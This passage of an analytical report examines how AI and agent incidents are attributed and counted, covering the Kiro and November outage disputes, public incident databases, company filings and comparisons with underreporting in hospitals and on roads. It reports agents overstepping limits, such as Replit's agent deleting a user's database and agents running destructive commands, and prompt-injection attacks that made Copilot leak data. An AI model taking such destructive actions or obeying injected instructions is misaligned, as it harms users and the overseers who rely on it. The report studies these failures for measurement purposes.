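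These accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whose mistake it was. Calling the problem a "bad installation" puts the fault on the installer, while calling it an "incompatibility" puts it on the equipment. L3Harris has asked the router's manufacturer to change its software. This dispute is much like the one over Kiro but involves no AI, so disputes about attribution are not unique to agents.

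The case that AI played some part is stronger for the outages at the banks and the NSA. Three people familiar with private talks told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed software patches for security flaws that AI models had found. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages.

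On 24 November Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, gave a similar explanation on the record. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, summarises it as "real-time AI cybersecurity patching". This could mean that an AI applied the patches, in which case an agent caused the glitches, or that people patched flaws that AI had found. The second reading is more likely, because Forlini cites CNBC figures that the bank had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on such flaws.

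AI could plausibly cause more breakages by finding more flaws that need fixing. If the risk of breaking something grows in proportion to the number of fixes, about 88% of the breakages from such fixes at Microsoft's October load would not have happened at the previous year's load. That figure is an upper limit on AI's share, because human researchers may have found some of the extra flaws.

Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the problem to a software release earlier that day. If that release was a security patch for a flaw that an AI had found, as it may have been, all these accounts would be consistent, but that still needs evidence. The banks also have a reason to favour the patching story, because it makes a release they failed to test properly look like a side effect of a worldwide emergency. Amazon, which sells Kiro, has the opposite incentive and blames the user.

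Even if the patching explanation is right, people disagree about what went wrong. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the AI may recommend a fix without accounting for what else it will break, while the person approving it sees only the recommendation. If so, some of the outages resulted from bad AI advice. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance sees the disruption as a consequence of necessary repairs, like closing a cracked bridge. On that view, anyone who counts the outages against AI should also count the break-ins that the patches prevented, a number nobody has published.

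News coverage can lose these distinctions. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, retells the Washington Sun's report under a headline in which AI "caused" the outages, but the article describes system updates meant to keep out AI-assisted attackers. Anyone counting from headlines would therefore record several AI failures where a reader of the full article would record some failed updates.

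There may not have been a wave of outages to explain. Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports from the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, so the week affected an unusual number of people. But Downdetector counted three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*).

Simple arithmetic supports the sceptics. If major outages happen independently at a rate of five every 30 days, the chance of three or more in any given five-day period is about 5%. A year has 73 such periods, so about four should contain a cluster like this by chance. If rushed patching had raised the rate by half, only about 6% of months would have had three or fewer major outages. These numbers show little sign of a surge, though one month can't rule out a smaller increase, and a count of outages doesn't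 reflect how unusual it is to ground flights nationwide.

The evidence establishes that an old defect took down Microsoft 365 and that a router problem stopped the flights. Officials have found no sign of a coordinated cyberattack. The evidence does not establish that an agent took any harmful action, that AI-written code failed, or that a patch for an AI-found flaw broke Chase. Secrecy may explain some of the gaps. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg he doubted the organisations were being fully candid. His doubt is a reason to want better evidence, but it is not evidence that AI was involved.

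The table counts the AI incidents among Amazon's four in March and four of the November outages (Microsoft, the FAA, Chase and the NSA).

| What counts as an AI incident | Amazon retail, March | Outages, November |
|---|---|---|
| Agent action | 0 | 0 |
| AI-written code | 0 | 0 |
| AI advice | 1 | 0 |
| Excess permissions | 0 | 0 |
| AI-prompted change | 0 | 0, or 2 on the word of Warner's office and unnamed sources |
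| Whatever the broadest claim covers | 4 | 4 |

The zeros mean "none reported", because they are based on what the organisations have disclosed. Even so, the share of failures that an analyst blames on AI can range from none to all, depending mostly on which row the analyst chooses.

### What attribution does to the rate

A hypothetical company shows how large the effect can be. It makes a million software changes a year, 600,000 of them with AI tools. Changes made without AI cause a severe failure 4 times in 10,000, compared with 5 times in 10,000 for comparable changes made with AI. The AI-assisted changes therefore cause 300 severe failures a year, 60 more than the same changes would have caused without AI. In most of the 300 cases, investigators also find a careless approval or an overly broad permission. The agent is the only cause they find in just six.

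| Rule | Failures attributed to AI | Per 100,000 AI-assisted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent was at fault | 6 | 1 |
| Failures above the rate for other changes | 60 | 10 |
| AI was involved in any way | 300 | 50 |

The strict rule counts only a tenth of the failures that AI adds, because it excludes every case in which a person or a permission also contributed. Such joint failures are probably typical, since agents mostly work under human supervision and in systems that people configured. Accepting the user-error argument would exclude the remaining six as well.

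The loose rule attributes 300 failures to AI tools, five times as many as it should. It would still attribute 240 to them if they were exactly as safe as engineers. The count also grows with use, and would rise to 450 if engineers started using AI for 900,000 of the million changes.

The comparison in the middle row is the best of the three, but it counts the extra failures without identifying them, so a court couldn't use it to decide who should pay for a particular outage. It also measures a net effect. If AI tools prevented 50 typing errors and caused 110 wrong deletions, the figure would still be 60, although the deletions might be far worse.

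A company that doesn't want to choose one rule can record every role AI played in an event, much as the Agent Incident Registry does with its causal-role labels, and let readers apply their own rule. Comparing AI-assisted changes with others requires a large group of changes made without AI, and such groups are becoming scarce. Once engineers use AI tools for nearly everything, Amazon will no longer be able to check its claim that they make no more mistakes with these tools than without them.

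## What public incident databases can and cannot count

Amazon can check its claims about AI tools against its own logs, but people outside the company mostly depend on public incident databases, which hold only events that somebody disclosed and somebody else recorded. These databases are good evidence that a kind of failure happens but poor evidence of how often, because their totals also rise when security researchers publish more or an old story returns to the news.

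### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit incidents. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by about May 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors happen to read an article about an incident and submit it, and an editor then decides whether it qualifies. If a few of the most active contributors stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents would probably fall.

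The OECD's monitor works without contributors. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then review about 1,000 AI-related groups a day and discard nearly all of them. The OECD says in one place that around 10 a day remain and in another that 30 do. The higher figure can't be the number of final entries, because at that rate the monitor would have gained about 16,000 entries between November 2024, when this method began, and May 2026. Its total in May 2026, including older entries, was 14,530.

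*The Agent Incident Registry* draws on the widest search for agent incidents, covering 17 kinds of source, including the general databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, and press and court records. Users' experiences mostly become public through social media, as Jason Lemkin's did when Replit's agent deleted his database. Atherton and McGregor let editors of the AI Incident Database rely on a first-hand post if it is the only direct evidence.

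Staff of the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) take records from the AI Incident Database and relabel them by cause, type of risk and severity. They don't collect events themselves, so a trend that appears in both sources is only one piece of evidence.

| Database | Source of entries | What one record stands for | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions, mostly news articles, that editors review | One event or traceable episode | 1,460 incidents (about May) |
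| OECD monitor | News articles that software groups and labels | One group of articles about an incident or hazard | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (about May) |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | One incident from that database | No more than the AI Incident Database |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | One event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | 487 records (September) |

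The OECD monitor holds about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but this ratio doesn't measure the difference in harm. The two databases use different thresholds and units, and the monitor's entries get much less human checking.

All of these collections are more likely to include events that make good stories. Mengesha and colleagues expect a sudden, dramatic failure with an articulate English-speaking victim to have the best chance of inclusion. An agent wiping a well-known investor's database fits this description. If an agent instead makes small errors in thousands of small suppliers' invoices, the errors will probably never be recorded, even if they cost the suppliers more than the investor lost.

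### Merging duplicates

The AI Incident Database separates reports, which are source documents, from incidents, which are the events they describe. Its record of the Kiro interruption at Amazon has five reports, including a personal blog post, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026). Another article, a lawsuit or an apology would not change the incident count.

Atherton and McGregor make one exception by allowing a record for a whole campaign alongside records for notable events within it, because people may want to look up either. Anyone who adds up the records will count those events twice.

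The OECD's software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in its incident monitor, and a language model decides whether they belong together. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Coverage of serious failures often lasts much longer. If an agent deletes a hospital's records in March, the hospital sues in June and a court rules in December, the monitor could list the deletion as three events.

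The registry's compilers merged duplicates by hand. They looked for shared identifiers, sources and quotations, for matching companies and dates, and for similar titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. This reduced 602 candidates to 487 records; without it, the total would have been 24% too high. But removing duplicates doesn't show how many events no source mentioned, and the compilers say their overlapping sources can't be used to estimate that number.

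Merging databases also requires deciding whether a missed merge or a wrong merge is worse. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. They told a language model to keep two records apart when unsure, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate while a wrong one erases an incident. That rule makes sense for preserving cases, but it raises the total.

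### What the Agent Incident Registry found

The registry is the most detailed public catalogue of agent failures. It covers disclosures from 2022 to 5 September 2026, and each record needs a working source and a supporting quotation. The compilers set aside 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source for them.

They also separate realised harm, which a real party suffered, from harm that somebody showed to be possible. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything. The title of a paper about it includes the phrase "real-world exploit", but the registry lists it as a demonstration because nobody documented a customer who lost data.

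In 336 of the 487 records, a generative AI system (one built on a model that produces text, code or images) took the action itself. Of these, 81 involved realised harm, or 24%. That figure depends almost entirely on how the events became public:

| Disclosure route | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: a real attack or attempted attack | 56 | 44 | 79% |
| Safety failure: harm or a near miss without an attacker | 38 | 34 | 89% |
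| Responsible disclosure: a reported weakness in a product | 164 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 | 1% |
| All routes | 336 | 81 | 24% |

Nearly three-quarters of the records come from disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve realised harm. If researchers had published twice as many of these, with the same results, the overall share of records involving realised harm would have dropped to about 15%, even though the agents would have hurt three more victims.

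A few websites also strongly affect the share of records that involve realised harm. One independent researcher's site, embracethered.com, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site's records raises the share to 31%, and excluding those from the ten largest sites raises it to 40%.

The usual 95% interval for the 24% figure runs from 20% to 29%, but it assumes that every record is independent. The compilers therefore resampled whole websites 10,000 times, keeping all the records from each site together, which widened the range to 15–38%. This wider range better reflects the uncertainty within the collection, but it can't account for failures that never reached any website.

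### Who acted, and how independently

The registry assigns each record one of four causal roles. In 380 records an agent acted, and 33% of these involved realised harm. The 380 include the 336 above and 44 about autonomous physical machines, and nearly all of those 44 involved realised harm. In 69 records the AI was the target of an attack, and 42% involved realised harm. In 36 a person acted on the AI's output, and 86% involved realised harm, presumably because bad advice rarely attracts attention until somebody follows it. In the last two, somebody only got a system to produce a response, and there was no realised harm.

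The compilers marked 113 of these role labels as debatable and calculated how much different labels could change the share of the 380 agent-acted records that involved realised harm. The share is lowest, at 27%, if every debatable record without harm counts as an agent's action and every debatable record with harm doesn't. It is highest, at 42%, if the reverse is true. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow this range, because it comes from disagreement about what the agent did.

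Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents such as Replit's, and 54% for fully autonomous ones. More autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but these shares can't establish that, because researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 92% of the assistant records and only 44% of the fully autonomous ones. The assistants' low share mostly reflects this difference in who wrote about them.

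Most of the pattern disappears when similar records are compared. Among safety failures, all four assistant records involved realised harm, compared with 13 of 16 for fully autonomous agents. Because these numbers are so small, the compilers also recalculated the share with realised harm across the full catalogue, giving each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure routes. The resulting shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

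Even a clear trend would not show which kind of agent does harm more often per run, because the registry does not record how often people use each kind. If assistants did harm ten times as often per run as autonomous agents, but researchers also published hundreds of harmless demonstrations of attacks on assistants, a larger share of the records for autonomous agents could still involve realised harm.

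There are two other reasons for caution. One curator assigned or settled all the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. The paper also discloses that its authors work for a company that sells agent-security products. Such a company benefits if agents look dangerous, and its staff may be more alert to attacks than to ordinary mistakes. But the paper repeatedly warns against treating its counts as failure rates, which makes it less likely that they were meant to exaggerate the danger.

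The registry is much better at showing what safety tests leave out. InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases all check whether an agent obeys malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads. The registry has 92 safety failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused realised harm. They include destructive commands that agents ran on their own. A company that tested its agent only with InjecAgent would miss all such failures. This conclusion doesn't require a failure rate, because a few well-documented cases are enough to show that a kind of failure can happen.

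### How the OECD monitor recorded Amazon's outages

The OECD has an entry for each of Amazon's two disputed sets of outages. A language model wrote the summaries and the reasons for inclusion, which differ considerably from Amazon's account. The March entry is titled *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*.

| Point in dispute | OECD entry | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause, December 2025 | Kiro "made unauthorized changes to production environments" | User error and misconfigured access controls |
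| Number of AWS outages linked to AI tools | "At least two" | One |
| What the December event disrupted | "Critical infrastructure" | One cost-reporting service in one region |
| Cause, March 2026 | "Inadequate review of AI-generated code" | No AI-written code, and AI tools involved in only one incident |

The word "unauthorized" in the OECD's December entry is doubtful. Nobody wanted Kiro to delete the environment, but its permissions allowed the deletion, which is Amazon's point about access controls.

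The reason for calling the event an incident is weaker still. The model's explanation was that cloud computing is critical infrastructure for many businesses, so the interruption disrupted critical infrastructure. But the services those businesses depend on kept running, and only a tool for viewing bills failed. The event could still be an incident under the OECD's definition if customers lost money, though the entry doesn't identify any who did.

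The March entry claims more than its evidence supports. Even the draft document that the Financial Times obtained mentioned only "GenAI-assisted changes", which need not contain any AI-written code. The model recorded these changes as AI-generated code and listed AWS services as affected, although the incidents under discussion were on the retail site.

Mistakes like these are a predictable result of the method. When an event enters the monitor, the model writes a summary based on three news articles, chosen partly for the prominence of the outlets. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It labels the summaries as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the entries as its official view. These warnings are adequate for someone reading a single entry, but they are lost when an analyst downloads a few thousand entries and counts them.

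Human editors were more careful. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* describes Kiro as "reportedly implicated" in the outage. The description on the Spanish-language page, *Incidente 1442* (2026), includes Amazon's claim that user error caused the outage, and the notes explain that the date is approximate.

It is less clear whether the event belongs in that database. Editors created the record in April 2026. The current guide, from October, requires an outage to have a serious effect, and nobody has published evidence that this event had one, so a strict editor might leave it out today.

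These differences in wording do not affect the totals. The cautious record adds one incident to its database, and the OECD's two entries add two to the monitor. On the broadest reading, those two entries cover at least six outages caused by AI, but Amazon would accept that AI contributed to at most one.

### Whether company filings fill the gaps

Companies know about many failures that journalists never hear of, so their disclosures could in principle correct the databases. Firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe important risks to investors in their filings, and can be held liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these filings match recorded AI incidents, not only those involving agents.

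The researchers merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016 and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI involved. Language models sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a human's on samples of each. For the 1,901 incidents with a filing both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

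In half of the cases (950), the company disclosed the risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 cases, it disclosed the risk both times. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, probably because system failures cost the company money and harms to the public often don't.

Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%), a less prominent result that matters more for counting failures. Companies can cover a type of risk much more easily. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" was enough to cover an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. In January 2026, Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". In April, hackers began using its AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts.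 Meta's next filing added more about agents but did not acknowledge the takeovers.

Amazon's filings covered the relevant type of risk for just 8 of 150 incidents. In December 2018 a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital, but neither the annual report before the accident nor the one after it mentioned any harm from AI. This doesn't necessarily break the rules, because the test is whether a reasonable investor would care. Amazon is so large that investors can reasonably ignore almost any single accident, and the interruption to Cost Explorer was far too small to matter to the share price.

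The headline figure of 50% also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. For the same filings and incidents, the undisclosed share falls to 42% if they use seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues make a good case for the 24 types, because with broader categories a warning about chatbot errors would count as disclosing damage to the information ecosystem.

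The study provides little evidence about incidents that never reached the news, because it starts from the same databases. It also leaves out companies that don't file with the regulator. That is a serious gap for agents, since OpenAI, which doesn't file, was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The study also has no data on what incidents cost, so it can't show whether a company hid an expensive risk or correctly judged it to be cheap.

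### When a count is a lower bound

Even if databases miss most failures, their totals might still show the minimum amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues call a database count a "hard lower bound", arguing that "the true harm cannot fall below what has already been recorded". Elsewhere they say, more carefully, that because so much goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

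The careful version is right, but the hard one holds only if every entry is true, in scope and not a repeat. Let c be the capture rate and f the share of entries that fail one of those tests. If N events really happened, the database has cN good entries, which make up a share 1 − f of its total:

Total entries = cN / (1 − f)

A database's total is no higher than the true number of events only if the share of events it captures and the share of its entries that are false or repeated add up to at most 100%. If it captures 1% of events, up to 99% of its entries can be false or repeated and the total will still be a valid minimum. If it captures 90%, as it might for deaths that make national news, the limit is 10%. For example, if 100 people die, the database records 90 of them, and 15% of its entries are false or repeated, it will show about 106 deaths.

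In practice, f can be high. The OECD monitor had 77 matches on chatbots and self-harm, but only three were separate cases, so f was 96%. The figure of 77 is still a safe minimum for the number of harmful conversations in 2025, which is estimated at about 4 million. It is a valid minimum for the number of people who physically harmed themselves or others only if the monitor missed at least 74 more cases. It may have missed that many, but we can't tell from the count.

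An entry can also be accurate but not meet a study's definition of harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied its own definition of AI harm, which requires a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behaviour, to part of the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 21 of 28 transport incidents met this definition, compared with 7 of 15 in health and social work. Across all sectors, about a third of the entries did not meet it.

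Filtering reduces the OECD monitor's count by a similar amount. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents in about May 2026, but Allmendinger and colleagues kept only 6,129 from it in September, when it had presumably grown. Some of the excluded entries were valid but duplicated incidents in the other two databases or dated from before 2016. Others described no actual harm or no real role for AI.

Entries are also hard to convert into numbers of victims. The AI Incident Database's 12 matches on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 described 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Six of the matches were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were general accounts. Two of the general accounts supplied nearly the whole total. One of those two was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which measures distress rather than bad replies. Counting only the individual cases would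 give a strict minimum of six.

The difference has no practical effect here, because even 110,025 is far below the estimate of 4 million. Mengesha and colleagues use the minimum only to rule out impossibly low estimates, and acknowledge that it rarely matters at present. It would start to matter for rarer harms, where an inflated minimum could rule out the correct answer.

The registry gives a more defensible minimum for agents because it has removed duplicates and marked which harms actually occurred. If we count only the records in which the compilers had high confidence, generative agents caused realised harm in at least 70 events between 2022 and early September 2026. Some of these records could still be wrong, since a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. But 70 is a much safer figure than 487, which includes hundreds of events in which nobody was harmed.

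Two minimum counts can't show whether harm rose or fell, even if both are correct. The AI Incident Database's two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025 could all be accurate even if the number of harmful conversations had fallen from a million to a thousand.

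## Underreporting in medicine, workplaces, roads and aviation

Measuring underreporting requires searching for harm without relying on reports, then checking how many of the cases found had been reported. Hospital researchers have done this for decades, and their results suggest that when staff don't report harm, it is usually because they don't think of it as something to report.

### Half the harm in American hospitals

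The best evidence is in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a July 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The office's reviewers read the medical records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. They found 299 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. In 2023 the office asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured these events, and 154 hospitals answered for 266 of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

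The hospitals had captured 94 events (35%) and missed 49%. The office couldn't tell whether they had captured the other 16%. "Half" is a cautious figure, because the share missed would be 65% if the hospitals had also missed all the unclear cases.

TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the hospitals' reasons for missing events. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, often because it was a known complication or side effect. In another 16%, recording that kind of event wasn't standard practice. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* notes that several hospitals required staff to disclose only events that led to serious injury or death. Staff had trouble telling 20% of the missed events apart from the patient's illness, and 4% happened after discharge. The hospitals thought their systems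 should have caught only 8% of the missed events.

The hospital or its staff did not think they should record 62% of the missed events. Recording all of these would have raised hospitals' capture rate from 35% to about 66%, even if staff had been no more diligent about recording other events.

The inspector general's definition includes harm that nobody could have prevented, which was more than half of the total, so a hospital could fairly object that it is too broad. Cancer drugs often make patients vomit, and staff will probably learn nothing from an incident report about it. Leaving out side effects is reasonable for a hospital that is looking for mistakes, but not for an official who wants to know how much harm hospitals do. The label "known complication" can also cover harm that better care would have avoided, such as many infections from catheters. Similarly, once everyone at a company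 knows that an agent sometimes overwrites files, engineers may stop treating an overwritten file as an incident.

Hospitals also use different definitions, so one may record an event that another ignores. The inspector general asked two federal agencies to help align them, and that recommendation is still open.

### Whether hospitals have improved

An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found that hospitals had missed 86% of events. The two studies counted different things, so the fall from 86% to 49% does not necessarily mean that hospitals improved that much.

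| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| When patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found by record review | 302 | 299 |
| Events for which hospitals answered | 293 (97%) | 266 (89%) |
| Where an event had to appear | Incident reporting system | Incident reporting or other surveillance system |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
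| Unclear | None | 16% |

The 2012 study counted an event as captured only if somebody had filed it in an incident reporting system. The 2025 study also counted events that hospitals caught in other ways. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals most often caught the 94 events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Incident reports seem to have come third, in which case they accounted for at most 38 of the 94. That is 14% of the 266 events, the same share as in 2012.

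Hospitals have therefore probably become better at searching for harm, but their staff may be no more likely to report it. The comparison is rough because of the unclear cases, and because hospitals had to look back about five years in the later study and two in the earlier one. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of its work on the subject, says only that hospitals "may have improved".

The two studies also show how better detection can create a false trend. Record reviewers found about 39 harm events per 100 patients in both samples, while the hospitals' own systems recorded about 5 per 100 in the first and 12 in the second. Someone who saw only the hospitals' figures would have concluded that harm had more than doubled. The inspector general warns that the harm rates can't be compared directly because its methods and the Medicare population changed. Harm may therefore have risen or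 fallen somewhat, but there is no sign that it doubled.

### Severe harm that nobody reports

In the 2012 study, hospital staff did not routinely report even the most severe harm. They had reported 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, or 11%, slightly below the share for all events. The unreported cases included four patients who died of bleeding after receiving blood thinners. Eighteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the reporting rates for severe events and for all events. The 2025 study also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm.

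Staff in the 2012 study reported every patient fall but only one of 17 catheter-related events. Whether an event looked like an accident seems to have affected reporting more than how badly it hurt the patient. A fall is sudden, visible and obviously not part of the treatment, while an infection takes days to develop and a fatal bleed in a very sick patient can look like a result of the illness.

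Hospitals also failed to report some of the events they had captured. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), federal or state rules required reports on 15 of the 94 captured events, and hospitals had reported five. The unreported events included two that contributed to a patient's death. Some of the missing reports resulted from confusion about definitions. One hospital didn't report a gut infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although reviewers found it had developed more than three days after admission. The inspector general counted "don't know" answers as not reported, so the true number of reports may be slightly higher.

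*Few adverse events reported to state systems* recounts that in 2012 the office thought low reporting to the states was probably due mainly to hospitals failing to identify events, rather than neglecting to report those they knew about. That doesn't explain the ten unreported events in the 2025 study, because the hospitals had identified them.

Clear definitions don't guarantee reporting, even when the harm is as easy to recognise as a broken hip. In September 2025 the inspector general found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital.

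### How a trigger tool works

Reading every page of every patient's file would take too long, so most reviewers use a trigger tool, a checklist of warning signs that something may have gone wrong. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, describe how a Swedish hospital with 650 beds used one every month for four years:

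1. The hospital picks 20 patients' records at random.
2. Nurses search each record for triggers, spending at most 20 minutes on it.
3. A doctor examines what they have found and decides, together with the nurses, whether medical care caused physical harm.
4. The team grades the harm, from temporary harm that needed treatment up to death, and judges whether better care could have prevented it.
5. The researchers check whether the event is in the hospital's voluntary reporting system.

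*Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety* (Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras, 2025) lists the 48 triggers in the Portuguese version of the tool. They include a return to surgery, a readmission within 30 days, a drop of more than 25% in haemoglobin, and a dose of naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. A trigger alone doesn't count as harm. A doctor may have given naloxone because the hospital gave the patient too much morphine, or because the patient overdosed at home.

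In Sweden the team found 271 harmful events in 960 records, and 20.5% of patients had at least one. The voluntary reporting system contained only 17 of the 271, or 6.3%. Allowing for chance, the share could be from about 4% to 10%. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* (Kannukene, Orrego and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of earlier studies that put the usual share at about 4%.

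Staff at the Swedish hospital filed 24,834 reports in the four years, or about 19 per 100 admissions. The record review found 28 harmful events per 100 records, and staff had reported only about a sixteenth of them. Most of their reports must have been about something else, such as near misses or harm that the reviewers would not have counted. A manager who saw only the two totals might think that staff were reporting about two-thirds of the harm. An AI company whose agents produce plenty of incident reports could make the same mistake.

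### How far reviewers agree

Trigger tools also miss harm. Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, reviewed 100 studies from 37 countries. On average, the most widely used tool flagged 86.6% of the records that contained harm and correctly left 68.2% of the others unflagged. Suppose 200 of 1,000 records contain harm. The tool would flag 173 of these and another 254 without harm. Doctors would then examine 427 records instead of 1,000, but would miss the other 27 with harm. These averages are rough because only about ten of the 75 studies that used the tool reported its accuracy.

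The last step depends on judgement. Kannukene and colleagues cite a review in which reviewers agreed on 83–94% of cases. Their average kappa was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This usually counts as substantial agreement, but it leaves a lot of room for dispute over individual cases.

Suppose two reviewers each find harm in 20% of records and agree on 89% of all records. Chance alone would make them agree on 68%, so:

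Kappa = (0.89 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.66

Most of the two reviewers' agreement is on records in which neither finds harm. Both find harm in 14.5% of records, and only one does in another 11%, so they agree on just 57% of the records in which at least one finds harm. Their estimates of the harm rate are still identical, because their disagreements cancel out. Record review can therefore be much better at estimating a harm rate than at deciding whether a particular patient was harmed.

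Disagreements don't cancel out if one team consistently uses a broader idea of harm. Pierdevara and colleagues found 718 events in 360 Portuguese records, about seven times as many per record as the Swedish team. Much of the gap comes from the Portuguese patients' longer hospital stays, which averaged 27 days. Per 1,000 days in hospital, there were about 74 events in Portugal and 33 in Sweden. The totals can't show whether the remaining gap reflects sicker patients, worse care or a lower threshold for harm.

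### Work injuries and the limits of first aid

American employers have a detailed written definition of a recordable injury, which is something many hospitals lack for incidents, but it creates problems of its own. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, requires employers that must keep injury logs to record any work injury that leads to death, loss of consciousness, days off, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. They must also record certain significant injuries that a doctor diagnoses. The rules list what counts as first aid, including closing a cut with adhesive strips and taking ibuprofen at over-the-counter strength. Stitches and prescription-strength ibuprofen count as medical treatment beyond first aid.

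The same cut can therefore be recordable or not, depending on how it is treated. Such a rule is easy to apply but also easy to exploit. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed occupational health practitioners for a 2009 report, more than a third said they had been pressured to give workers insufficient treatment to hide or play down an injury.

A company could create the same incentive for its engineers by defining an agent incident as any event that requires a rollback (a return to an earlier version of the software). Engineers who wanted a low count could repair the damage by hand, even if a rollback would be quicker and safer. A definition based on what the customer lost would be harder to apply, but it would not give engineers a reason to choose the worse repair.

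The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the national workplace injury rate from the injury logs of a sample of employers. In 2006 Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues at Michigan State University matched employers' reports with workers' compensation claims and other records. They estimated that the national system missed up to 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses in Michigan. The estimate covers only one state, and a misspelled name can make a recorded injury look like a missing one, but such errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

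The bureau counts deaths by comparing death certificates, compensation records, news reports and other documents, rather than relying on its employer survey. It generally looks for at least two sources for each death. This takes a lot of work per case, but it is practical because deaths are far rarer than cuts. Companies could do the same with their agents' worst failures by checking engineers' reports against refunds, legal claims and customer complaints.

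### Crashes that the police never hear about

More severe road crashes are more likely to be recorded. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimates that about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are never reported to police, while almost every fatal crash is recorded. Drivers can settle minor damage between themselves without involving the police.

This makes it hard to compare human drivers with driverless cars. Companies that run driverless cars must report many small collisions that human drivers would never mention to the police, so comparing all of the companies' reports with police records would make driverless cars look worse than they are.

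Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares similar kinds of crash and adjusts the human rate for underreporting. For crashes in which anyone reports an injury, it assumes that police records miss 32% and raises the human rate to match. For example, if police record two such crashes per million miles for human drivers and driverless cars have 0.8, the driverless rate is 60% lower before the adjustment. Dividing the human rate by 0.68 raises it to 2.94, which makes the driverless rate 73% lower.

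Adjusting the human crash rate for underreporting is reasonable, but it favours Waymo, and a national estimate of underreporting may be wrong for the few cities where Waymo operates. Readers who distrust the adjustment can use the unadjusted rate. If driverless cars still have a lower crash rate, the conclusion doesn't depend on how many crashes people fail to report. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates of crashes that set off an airbag or cause serious injuries, so those comparisons are harder to dispute.

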